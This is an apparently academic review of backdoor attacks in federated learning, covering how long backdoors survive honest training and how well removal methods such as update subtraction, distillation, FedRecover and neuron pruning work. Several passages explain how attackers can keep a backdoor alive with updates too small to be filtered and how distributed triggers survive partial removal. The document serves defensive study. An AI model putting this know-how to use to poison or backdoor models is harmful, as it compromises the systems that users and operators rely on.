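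Real attackers don't add a constant amount. Once the global model gives the target label on triggered inputs, a malicious client has little left to train, so $v$ would probably level off before 2.0. But this also makes a backdoor easy to maintain. With 1% removal, the attackers can hold $v$ at 0.5 by adding 0.005 per round, a fortieth of C's first undefended contribution, and so small a change would be hard to detect with a filter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker with fewer than 1% of the clients could keep the backdoor in the model without lowering accuracy on the main task.

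Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, model the same contest as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. In their setting the trainers take turns to update the model, and nobody averages the results. Planting the backdoor takes $\tau$ malicious steps, and it then stays active through up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row. If a share $p$ of trainers is malicious and $q = 1-p$ is honest, the backdoor is active for this share of the time in the long run:

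$$P = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_A + \mu_I}, \qquad \mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}} .$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the expected number of steps the backdoor stays active, and $\mu_I$ is the expected number of steps the attackers need to restore it. If honest steps leave a partly planted backdoor unchanged, $\mu_I = 1/p$. If one honest step erases all partial progress, $\mu_I = 1/p^{\tau}$. With 10% malicious trainers, $\tau = 5$ and $\pi = 10$, the backdoor is active 68.6% of the time under the first assumption and 0.02% under the second.

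On CIFAR-10, Seddik and colleagues estimated that a patch backdoor took 2 malicious steps to plant and lasted through 27 honest ones. With those values and 10% malicious trainers, the formula gives a backdoor that is active between 64% and 95% of the time. When half of their 100 trainers were malicious, honest training alone left the attack success rate (ASR) at 99.52%. Checking a tenth of the steps, and choosing trainers less often once they were caught cheating, reduced it to 7.20%. These figures don't transfer directly to federated learning, where averaging dilutes each malicious contribution.

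### Why honest training removes so little

With the usual training loss for classifiers, the gradient for $v$ on a single image is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = (p_{\text{speed}} - y_{\text{speed}})\, s ,$$

where $p_{\text{speed}}$ is the probability the model gives to "speed limit", $y_{\text{speed}}$ is 1 if that is the image's label and 0 if not, and $s$ is 1 if the image contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. On a clean image $s$ is 0, so the gradient is 0 however large $v$ has become. Clients A and B could train indefinitely without reducing it. If they had even a few stop signs with yellow squares and correct labels, the gradient would be positive and training would push $v$ down.

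In real networks, honest training can disturb a backdoor by accident when it changes weights that the backdoor and the ordinary task both use. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about a single weight. If a good model for the ordinary task uses that weight, any honest round may overwrite the attacker's value, and the chance that the value survives falls with every round.

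Accidental removal slows down as the model converges. The gradient on clean images is proportional to the model's error, so if a typical error falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient becomes about 50 times smaller. If the learning rate, which scales each training step, also falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the steps become about 5,000 times smaller.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and found that backdoors planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000, when the model was converging, tended to last a long time. Early in training, all clients are learning the same common patterns, and their combined update is large enough to overwrite the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out when averaged.

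Large networks also have more capacity than the ordinary task needs, so a backdoor can use some of the spare capacity without competing with the task. Tests of clean accuracy don't measure what else a model has learned. In the same word-prediction model, 94% of the weights belonged to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. A client updates the embeddings only of words in its own data, so honest training rarely changes the weights that an unusual trigger sentence relies on.

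Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned (further trained) image classifiers with four kinds of backdoor. They used all the clean data available so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure to remove the backdoor. Along the straight line from the original weights $\theta_0$ to the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the target label on triggered images, stayed low for all the backdoors except BadNets, a simple fixed patch.

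When Wei and colleagues continued along the line beyond $\theta_1$, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the clean loss hardly changed. Their explanation treats the backdoored model as sitting at the bottom of a valley in the backdoor loss. Near the bottom, moving $t$ times the distance from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ raises that loss by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)^{\top} H\, (\theta_1-\theta_0),$$

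where $H$ describes how steeply the valley curves in each direction. Moving twice as far therefore raises the loss four times as much. Ordinary fine-tuning stops too early, because it has no reason to keep moving once the clean loss is low. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes another analysis in which the size of the weights barely changed during fine-tuning.

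*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original distribution removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Training must then end at the clean model. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and the model still has the backdoor at some of them.

### Further training without the attacker

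*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well honest training removes a backdoor after the attacker has gone. Wu and colleagues trained models with ten clients whose data were evenly mixed. One client was malicious and took part from the first round. The nine honest clients then trained the finished model further on their own data. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over five runs, and compares it with that of a model they retrained from scratch without the attacker.

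| Data and network | After the attack | After further honest training | Retrained without the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small network | 98.9 | 77.2 | 0.3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), VGG9 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 94.7 | 93.0 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 86.9 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| German traffic signs, AlexNet | 96.0 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
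| Film reviews (IMDB), DistilBERT | 100 | 100 | 8.9 |
| Yelp reviews, DistilBERT | 100 | 100 | 0.2 |

Honest training never brought the ASR below 76%, even though the server knew who the attacker was and every remaining client was honest. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with VGG16 went from 84.1% to 84.2%, so the honest clients had almost nothing left to learn.

Wu and colleagues don't say how long the honest clients trained or at what learning rate, and both could change the test's result. The ASR can also stay the same while the backdoor weakens. In the toy model, $v$ could fall from 2.0 to 0.6 without changing the ASR, because the trigger works at any value above 0.5. A fall of two percentage points in the ASR therefore doesn't mean that honest training removed only 2% of the backdoor.

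### When backdoors do fade

Other experiments found much less durable backdoors. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let an attacker contribute in only one round, the backdoor worked almost perfectly at once and then gradually weakened. Zhang and colleagues trained a next-word model on Reddit posts and found that the success rate of an existing type of attack dropped below 50% within 11 rounds of the attacker leaving and to zero within 24. They say that retraining the model for a few epochs, or passes through the data, is enough to erase such backdoors.

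*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a backdoor can survive ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments used centrally trained image classifiers. In one test on CIFAR-10, where the trigger was a pattern blended into the image, the ASR was still 97.8% after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning that Sha, He and colleagues recommend uses a much higher learning rate.

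At a learning rate of 0.1, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy fell. Sha and colleagues therefore repeatedly raise the rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lower it again, so that the large steps remove the backdoor and the small ones restore clean accuracy. In later epochs the peak is 0.001. This schedule cut the ASR of the blended trigger from 99.8% to 8.1%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. The result fits Wei and colleagues' account, since larger steps can move the weights further from the backdoored model.

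The amount of clean data matters too. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set (10,000 images), the method reduced the blended trigger's ASR to 4.4%, but with 10% it left the ASR at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 made the method work with 10% of the data, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

Some triggers are easier to forget than others. In Wei and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning worked on the simple patch but not on the three subtler triggers. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor triggered by green cars was less durable than one triggered by cars in front of a striped wall. They suspect this is because green cars are closer to what honest clients' data contain. In the gradient above, an honest client with something like a green car has an $s$ above 0 and a correct label.

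The length of the attack probably explains much of the remaining difference. In the toy model with 1% removal, an attack that stops after 29 rounds has only just made the trigger work, and the trigger stops working 2 rounds later. If the attack continues until $v$ has settled, the trigger works for another 137 rounds after the attack ends. Wu and colleagues' attacker took part from the start, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker contributed once.

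### Durability in recent experiments

Newer results mostly point to longer-lasting backdoors. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on federated learning, attackers controlled 10% of clients for 200 rounds, and the ASR on two text tasks stayed above 95% for the next 200 rounds of training. One task used Reddit posts and the same general type of network as Zhang and colleagues' next-word model, whose backdoor lost half its success within 11 rounds. The difference can't be attributed to a single cause, because Zhang and colleagues limited how often their attacker took part and clipped every update, while the benchmark used a particularly forceful attack.

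Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that older attacks fade because they tie the backdoor closely to the ordinary task, so honest updates can dilute it. They report that a backdoor lasts longer when it is more separate from that task. This agrees with the role of spare capacity, and it means a defender can't assume today's attacks will fade as quickly as those of 2018.

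*STAIN-FL* (2026) found that the timing of malicious contributions strongly affects how long a backdoor lasts. Depending on the timing, the backdoor's success rate took 53 or 250 rounds to settle below 25%. The stronger backdoor faded faster, contrary to what the theory for convex losses would suggest. In one configuration, the success rate never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack.

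The decline was also uneven, with a rapid fall to about 40% followed by a slow decline that could last hundreds of rounds. A single removal rate $r$ can't easily produce that shape. One possible explanation is that part of the backdoor sits in weights that honest clients keep changing and the rest in weights they hardly change. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image models, the backdoor weakened after the attack but then grew stronger again while honest clients continued training.

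To apply Sha and colleagues' remedy, a server needs clean data and a high learning rate. The honest clients have plenty of data, but any attacker still in the federation could use the extra rounds to replant the backdoor. If the server works alone with a reference set of 500 images, as in the SCRUB-FL experiments, it has a tenth of the smallest amount that Sha and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

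## Can the server remove a backdoor by subtracting the attackers' updates?

Further training on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place. If the server knows which clients were malicious and has a record of their updates, it can try to subtract those updates from the converged model. Wu and colleagues proposed this at a workshop in 2023 and developed it in their 2024 paper. Their method needs no help from any client, so it doesn't depend on the attackers' cooperation.

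### The subtraction rule

After one round of the traffic-sign example, $u$ had risen from 0.8 to 1.0 and $v$ from 0 to 0.2. Client C had changed $u$ by 0.2 and $v$ by 1.0 in its own copy, which counted for a fifth of the average, so C contributed 0.04 to $u$ and 0.2 to $v$. Subtracting these amounts gives $u = 0.96$ and $v = 0$, which is exactly the model the server would have had if C had sent the model back unchanged.

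Over many rounds it gets harder. Suppose $N$ clients count equally and all take part in each of $K$ rounds. Let $M_0$ be the initial model, $\Delta M_{t,j}$ client $j$'s update in round $t$ and $\Delta M_t$ the average of these updates. The converged model is

$$M_K = M_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta M_t, \qquad \Delta M_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Delta M_{t,j} .$$

If attacker $i$ had never joined, each average would cover the other $N-1$ clients, so it would be $(N\,\Delta M_t - \Delta M_{t,i})/(N-1)$. Adding these up gives

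$$M'_K = M_0 + \frac{N}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta M_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta M_{t,i} + \sum_{t=1}^{K}\epsilon_t .$$

The last term is an unknown correction. From the second round on, the honest clients trained a model that the attacker had already changed, so their updates differ from the ones they would have sent without the attacker.

With few clients, the factor $N/(N-1)$ makes things worse. It enlarges every past change by 11% when there are ten clients, and by 25% when there are five. Wu and colleagues avoid this by pretending that the attacker took part in every round but always sent an update of zero. The average then still covers $N$ clients, and the rule becomes

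$$M'_K = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta M_{t,i} + \sum_{t=1}^{K}\epsilon_t .$$

The server subtracts the middle term and leaves the correction for a later repair step. It needs to keep only a running total of each client's updates.

The rule assumes the server took a plain average. If the server clipped updates before averaging them, it has to add up the clipped versions. If it took the coordinate-wise median, no fixed share of the result belongs to the attacker, so the server has nothing well defined to subtract.

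### Does subtraction guarantee removal?

Wu and colleagues write that subtracting the attacker's updates guarantees complete removal of the backdoor. They argue that only those updates can put a backdoor into the model, so a model without them can't have one, and they extend this argument from one round to the next.

The argument holds for the first round, but after that it leaves out $\epsilon_t$. Suppose C adds 0.02 to $v$ per round for 100 rounds, and honest training removes 1% of $v$ each round. Then $v$ ends at about 1.27, because C contributed 2.0 and the honest clients contributed about −0.73. Subtracting C's 2.0 leaves $v$ at about −0.73, when it would have been 0 without C. Here the error happens to help the defender, since a yellow square now makes the model less likely to answer "speed limit".

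Honest training can also strengthen a backdoor, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw after the attacker had left. If C had contributed 1.0 to $v$ and honest training another 0.6, subtracting C's updates would leave $v$ at 0.6, and the trigger, which needs 0.5, would still work. So subtraction isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Wu and colleagues tested subtraction on the same backdoored models they used to study further honest training. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for three of their eight combinations of data and network.

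| Model | CIFAR-10, VGG16: clean | ASR | Traffic signs, AlexNet: clean | ASR | Film reviews, DistilBERT: clean | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the attack | 84.1 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 100 |
| After subtraction | 32.9 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 5.6 |
| After subtraction and distillation | 84.8 | 2.2 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 7.5 |
| After subtraction and honest training | 84.3 | 0.6 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 7.6 |
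| New network, distillation only | 78.6 | 1.7 | 98.3 | 7.5 | 88.1 | 12.3 |
| Retrained without the attacker | 84.3 | 3.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 8.9 |

Subtraction alone reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 84.1% to 32.9%. The attacker had been training on the ordinary task too, and nine clients' later updates had built on its contributions. An ASR of zero in such an inaccurate model is little evidence about the backdoor itself. The network that classified only 11.2% of traffic signs correctly had lost most of its ability to recognize signs, and it may have lost its response to the sticker in the same way.

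On the film reviews, by contrast, subtraction lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, probably because the clients were only fine-tuning a language model that already worked, so their updates were small. The 5.6% ASR isn't evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the task has only two possible answers and a model with 92.4% clean accuracy gets about that share of reviews wrong anyway.

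The models whose accuracy had been restored by distillation provide better evidence. In all eight combinations, their ASR was lower than the retrained model's or within 0.2 percentage points of it. The main results don't include the share of triggered inputs that these models classified correctly, so the models might still assign those inputs wrong labels other than the target.

### Repair by knowledge distillation

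Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the student is the damaged model left after subtraction, and the teacher is the original converged model, backdoor included. The server runs both on a set of public images and adjusts the student to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x}\Bigl\{\alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\sigma(M_K(x)/T),\ \sigma(M'_K(x)/T)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(M'_K(x), y\bigr)\Bigr\} .$$

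$M_K(x)$ and $M'_K(x)$ are the teacher's and student's raw class scores, and $\sigma$ turns these scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. CE is the usual classification loss against the true label $y$. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes the last term, so the images need no labels.

Raising the temperature $T$ makes the teacher's probabilities less one-sided. If the teacher scores "stop" at 5, "give way" at 2 and "speed limit" at 1, the probabilities at $T = 1$ are 94%, 5% and 2%. At $T = 5$ they are 50%, 27% and 22%, and the student learns much more about how the classes relate to each other. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. After training, the server sets $T$ back to 1.

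A poisoned model can teach a clean one without passing on the backdoor, because the attacker designed the backdoor to have no effect on clean inputs. When an image has no yellow square, $v$ adds nothing to the teacher's scores, so a teacher with $v = 2$ gives the same answers as one with $v = 0$. The student is trained only on the teacher's answers to images without the square, so it can't learn how the teacher responds to the square.

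This stops being true if enough of the public images contain the trigger. Wu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding triggered images to the distillation set and repeating the experiment ten times. The student did not acquire the backdoor when these images made up less than 10% of the set.

For a patch that someone must add to an image, 10% is a generous margin. Semantic triggers are harder to keep out, since public images may contain them naturally and the server can't screen for an unknown trigger. Wu and colleagues argue that such features are rare, counting 21 cars with the relevant stripes among 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. That is 0.4% of those images and about 0.04% of the full 60,000. However, the 10% threshold comes from one simple dataset, and a rarer or stronger trigger might need fewer examples. If the server gathers its images from the open web, attackers may also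 have planted triggered ones there.

The distillation set was as large as one client's dataset (thousands of images on CIFAR-10) and came from the same source as the clients' data. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?*, point out that a server may not realistically have such data, even without labels.

### How much of the removal is due to subtraction?

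Wu and colleagues also tried distilling the poisoned teacher into a new, randomly initialised network without subtraction. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the new network's ASR was 1.7%, slightly lower than with subtraction. The server didn't have to identify the attacker or store any updates. However, clean accuracy was lower, at 78.6% instead of 84.8% with VGG16 and 68.4% instead of 79.4% with MobileNet.

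This suggests that subtraction may matter at least partly because it gives distillation a better starting point than random weights. A test on handwritten digits with four attackers also supports this. Each attacker had a separate trigger that turned a 6 into a different digit. When the server subtracted only Attacker 1's updates, the other three backdoors worked as well as before, but after distillation their success rates were low too. When the server subtracted two attackers' updates, distillation removed all four backdoors.

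Distillation on clean images can't push $v$ down directly, for the same reason that honest training can't. One possible explanation is that repairing a badly damaged network moves the weights a long way, and Wei and colleagues found that distance from the poisoned model is what raises the backdoor loss. The paper doesn't include a useful control, which would be to subtract an honest client's updates, distil, and see whether the backdoor survives.

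The result was worse when the four attackers worked together. In this distributed attack, each attacker trained on one piece of a trigger, and the finished model responded to the whole trigger. Wu and colleagues subtracted the updates of the attacker who had used piece 2 and then distilled. Piece 2 alone no longer worked, but the complete trigger still did. They had to remove the updates of at least two of the four attackers to stop it from working. A server that had found one attacker and tested the model only on that attacker's piece would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

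Wu and colleagues also varied how unevenly the digits were divided among clients. The ASR after distillation stayed below 0.2% in every case, but they did not repeat this test on harder data.

### Recomputing the honest updates

Other methods try to work out the correction term instead of repairing the damage afterwards. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed FedEraser, which rebuilds the model from stored updates with some help from the remaining clients.

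1. During training, the server saves every client's update at regular intervals, for example every second round.
2. To erase a client, the server returns to the initial model and applies the other clients' first saved updates. These need no correction, because the erased client had not yet influenced anyone.
3. For each later saved round, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model and send new updates.
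4. The server gives each new update the length of the old one, averages the results and applies them.

For client $k$, with saved update $U_k$ and new update $\hat U_k$, the calibrated update is

$$\tilde U_k = \lVert U_k\rVert\, \frac{\hat U_k}{\lVert \hat U_k\rVert} .$$

Suppose client A's saved update changed $u$ by 0.3 and $v$ by −0.4, because training on the poisoned model happened to reduce the response to yellow squares. This update has length 0.5. The rebuilt model has no such response, and a short training run on it changes $u$ by 0.1 and $v$ by 0. The calibrated update takes its direction from this short run, which C did not influence, and its length from the saved update, so it changes $u$ by 0.5 and $v$ by 0.

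Using every second round and half the usual local training makes this about four times as fast as retraining. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, it took 751 seconds instead of 3,010 and reached an accuracy of 56.2%, about half a percentage point below retraining. Liu and colleagues also tried adding up the remaining clients' saved updates without recalibrating them, which leaves out the correction much as plain subtraction does. That took 0.13 seconds, but accuracy was only 40.8%, about 15 percentage points lower than with the correction.

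The FedEraser paper does not test the method on backdoors. It measures success by membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given example was in the training data. The attack's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.951 on the original CIFAR-10 model to 0.629 on the rebuilt one. This drop is good evidence of forgetting for privacy purposes, but it doesn't show how the rebuilt model would respond to a backdoor trigger.

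Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, leave most of the recalculation to the server. It saves all the global models and client updates during training. Once someone has identified the malicious clients, it starts again from a new model and replays the training without them, estimating what each remaining client would have sent:

$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t) .$$

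Here $\bar g_t^i$ is the update client $i$ originally sent in round $t$, which in this method is the gradient of its loss. $\bar w_t$ is the old, poisoned model in that round, and $\hat w_t$ is the rebuilt one. $\tilde H_t^i$ approximates how quickly the client's gradient changes as the model changes. Suppose a client originally sent 0.5 for a weight that was 1.0 in the old model and is 0.6 in the rebuilt one. If the rate of change is 0.5, the estimated update is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 1.0) = 0.3. The second term estimates, for each client in each round, the correction that Wu and colleagues leave unknown.

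Estimation errors would build up if the server relied on this alone, so it asks the clients for exact updates in the first few rounds, at regular intervals after that and in the last few rounds. It also asks for one whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

On MNIST, with 40 malicious clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, the backdoor's ASR was 100%. FedRecover and retraining both reduced it to 1% with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover required 88% less computation and communication from the clients. Because the server reruns the aggregation, FedRecover also works with rules such as the median, for which subtraction has no meaning.

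Cao and colleagues prove that the rebuilt model stays within a fixed distance of the retrained one, and that the distance shrinks to zero if the estimates are exact. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, and they acknowledge that neural networks may not meet this condition.

This requires storage on the server. In a hypothetical federation where 100 clients all take part in each of 1,000 rounds and the model takes up 4 megabytes, Wu and colleagues' running totals need 400 megabytes. FedEraser needs 200 gigabytes if it saves every second round, and FedRecover needs 404 gigabytes. For a model a thousand times larger, FedRecover would need about 400 terabytes.

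### Methods that need the attacker's help

Halimi and colleagues wanted a method that stores nothing. In theirs, the client that is leaving reverses its own training. It looks for a model that does as badly as possible on its data, by taking steps that increase its loss instead of reducing it. The loss has no upper limit, so unlimited steps would end in a useless model. The client therefore has to stay within a distance $\delta$ of a reference model:

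$$w \leftarrow P\bigl(w + \eta\, \nabla F_i(w)\bigr), \qquad w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\bigl(N w^T - w_i^{T-1}\bigr) .$$

$F_i$ is the client's loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ moves the model back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The reference $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the average of the other clients' models in the last round. It still contains whatever the departing client contributed in earlier rounds, which the gradient ascent steps have to remove. The remaining clients then train the resulting model for a few rounds.

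With five clients on MNIST, one round of this further training gave a clean accuracy of 95.3% and an ASR of 11.38%. Retraining needed more than five rounds to match this. The clients sent 167 megabytes to reach a clean accuracy of 98.13%, compared with 453 megabytes for retraining, and on other datasets the reduction was as much as 24-fold.

But the client with the backdoor has to carry out the unlearning. Halimi and colleagues had in mind hospitals or banks that choose to leave a federation, and they used a backdoor to check whether the model had forgotten a client's data. An attacker could refuse or send back anything. The server can't do the unlearning itself because it doesn't have the client's data. *FedQUIT* (2024), which uses distillation and needs neither stored updates nor public data, has the same limitation because it runs on the departing client's device.

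More recent work has the same difficulty. Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, look for the individual weights that carry the most information about the data to be forgotten, and reset them to their values before training. They score weight $\theta_i$ by

$$\mathrm{TIS}(\theta_i) = \left(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}(D_T)/\partial\theta_i^2}{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}(D)/\partial\theta_i^2}\right)^2 ,$$

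where $D_T$ is the data to be forgotten and $D$ is all the training data. A second derivative measures how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves. The score is high for a weight that matters a lot for the target data and little for the rest, as $v$ does for client C.

The experiment used MNIST and five clients, one of them malicious, and was repeated 20 times. The percentage results are less convincing than the abstract's claim that the method effectively neutralises the trigger.

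| | Before unlearning | After resetting weights | Retrained without the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASR | 99.99 | 10.14 | 0.11 |
| Triggered images classified correctly | 0.01 | 57.41 | 99.14 |

Balordi and colleagues aim for an ASR of about 10% because random guessing among ten digits would give that rate. The retrained model's 0.11% is a better standard, and by that measure much of the backdoor's effect remains. More than two fifths of triggered images still get a wrong answer. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 percentage points for the ASR and 21 for correct answers.

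These figures are for resetting alone, and brief retraining would probably improve them. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, though, one epoch of retraining nearly eliminated the difference between resetting the highest-scoring weights and resetting random ones, so it isn't clear how much the scoring would help in practice. The method also relies on every client, including the one that planted the backdoor, to report its second derivatives honestly.

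In 2026, *Forgetting to Witness* combined distillation from a deliberately incompetent teacher with a term that aligns attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a network's middle layers respond to. The idea is that a backdoor makes these layers respond to the area containing the trigger, so a student that matches clean attention maps should stop responding to that area.

The table compares the main methods. The results in the last column come from different attacks and datasets, so they don't rank the methods.

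| Method | What the server stores | Who takes part | Cost | ASR after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction and distillation | One running total per client | Server only | A large set of public images | 2.2% (CIFAR-10, VGG16) |
| FedEraser | Updates from every second round | All remaining clients | About a quarter of retraining time | Not tested |
| FedRecover | Every update and global model | Server, with remaining clients in some rounds | 12% of the clients' retraining cost | 1% (MNIST) |
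| Projected gradient ascent | Nothing | The client to be erased, then the others | 37% of retraining's communication (MNIST) | 11.4% (MNIST, after one round) |
| Resetting weights | Nothing during training | Every client, including the one to be erased | About 30% of retraining time | 10.1% (MNIST) |

Against an uncooperative attacker, only the first three are realistic, and all of them need a record of separate client updates.

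### Finding the attackers and keeping the records

Wu and colleagues leave the detection of malicious clients to other methods and give their own method the attackers' identities. Removal is still useful when attackers can be detected, because detection may come too late. A server that recognised attackers at once would exclude them and have nothing to remove, but Cao and colleagues point out that a detector often needs many updates from a client before it can be confident, and by then the client has poisoned the model.

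Detectors sometimes miss attackers and sometimes flag honest clients. The distributed attack shows what can happen when the server misses some of the attackers. Flagging an honest client also does harm. Suppose the server wrongly subtracts the updates from client B, the only client with images of snow-covered signs. Distillation can restore the model's knowledge of those signs, since the teacher still has it, but only if the public images include snow-covered signs. Retraining without B would lose that knowledge altogether.

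Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover matches retraining even when the detector misses some attackers or wrongly flags some honest clients. When the detector misses an attacker, matching retraining is a weak assurance, because that attacker can poison a retrained model too. FedRecover does give the attacker fewer chances to do so than retraining would, because the server requests exact updates in only a small share of rounds.

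Keeping records is also a problem. Halimi and colleagues avoid storing any because practical systems usually discard client updates for privacy. Wu and colleagues' running totals take up much less space and reveal less than a full history would, but the server can't compute them under secure aggregation. The server must also start keeping records before it knows of any attack. Otherwise, it can't use any of these three methods and can only work on the model itself.

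Attackers can also exploit unlearning itself. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Badfu* that a malicious client can use seemingly legitimate deletion requests to introduce a backdoor into the global model. The server therefore has to repeat any check for backdoors after each deletion, even if the model passed it before.

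## Why not prune the neurons that carry the backdoor?

The server needs a record of the attackers' updates to cancel them. Without one, it has only the converged model to work on, and an obvious idea is to remove the parts that respond to the trigger. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, applies this idea to neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Each neuron combines the previous layer's outputs into a single number, its activation, and passes it on.

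### Removing the quietest neurons

Fine-Pruning builds on an earlier finding that triggered inputs activate neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. Without the trigger, the server can't look for these neurons directly, but it can look for neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) describes the pruning as follows.

1. The server runs clean images through the model and records each neuron's average activation.
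2. It removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. It stops before accuracy on a validation set falls below a chosen threshold.

The server then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone often leaves a backdoor in place, but pruning should already have removed the neurons that carried it.

### One neuron with two jobs

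Pruning works well if the neurons that carry the backdoor aren't also needed for clean images. To see what happens when they are, suppose the last hidden layer of a traffic-sign model has only four neurons. Stop, speed-limit and give-way signs each make up 30% of the clean images. The other 10% are roadworks signs, which in this example are yellow triangles.

| Neuron | Responds to | Average activation on clean images | Weights to the answers |
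| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Octagons | 0.3 | stop 2 |
| 2 | Circles | 0.3 | speed limit 2 |
| 3 | Triangles | 0.4 | give way 2, roadworks 1.5 |
| 4 | Yellow | 0.1 | roadworks 1, speed limit 1.5 |

A neuron's activation is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if not, except that the attacker's training has raised neuron 4's activation for the yellow square to 4. The model multiplies each activation by the weights in the last column and gives the answer with the highest total.

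A roadworks sign activates neurons 3 and 4. It scores 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 for "roadworks", 2 for "give way" and 1.5 for "speed limit", so the model classifies it correctly. A stop sign with a yellow square scores 2 for "stop", 4 × 1 = 4 for "roadworks" and 4 × 1.5 = 6 for "speed limit", so the backdoor makes the model classify it as "speed limit".

Neuron 4 is the least active on clean images, so the server removes it first. The stop sign with the square now scores 2 for "stop" and 0 for everything else. But a roadworks sign scores 2 for "give way" and only 1.5 for "roadworks", so the model misreads every roadworks sign, and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If the server allows a loss of only one percentage point, it has to keep neuron 4, and the backdoor remains. Without a response to yellow, the model can't distinguish roadworks signs from give-way signs, so fine-tuning after pruning would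 have to rebuild that response in another neuron.

Wehbi and colleagues call this problem neuron entanglement: the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

### Letting the clients vote

Fine-Pruning needs clean images that are representative of the model's inputs, and a federated server may not have them. *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) moves the first step to the clients. Each client measures the neurons' average activations on its own data and sends the server either a ranking of the neurons or votes on which to prune. Clients don't send the activations themselves, because these would reveal more about their data and an attacker could easily distort the average with false values.

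With rankings, the server averages the positions that $N$ clients give to neuron $i$. With votes, it tells the clients what share $p$ of the layer to prune, and each client marks that share of neurons:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n}, \qquad V_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_{i,n}, \quad V_{i,n} \in \{0,1\} .$$

Voting limits what one attacker can do. With ten clients and 50 neurons, a false ranking can move a neuron's average position by up to 4.9 places, while a false vote changes its average vote by at most 0.1. The server prunes in the resulting order until accuracy on a small validation set drops too far. If it has no validation set, it can ask the clients to report accuracy.

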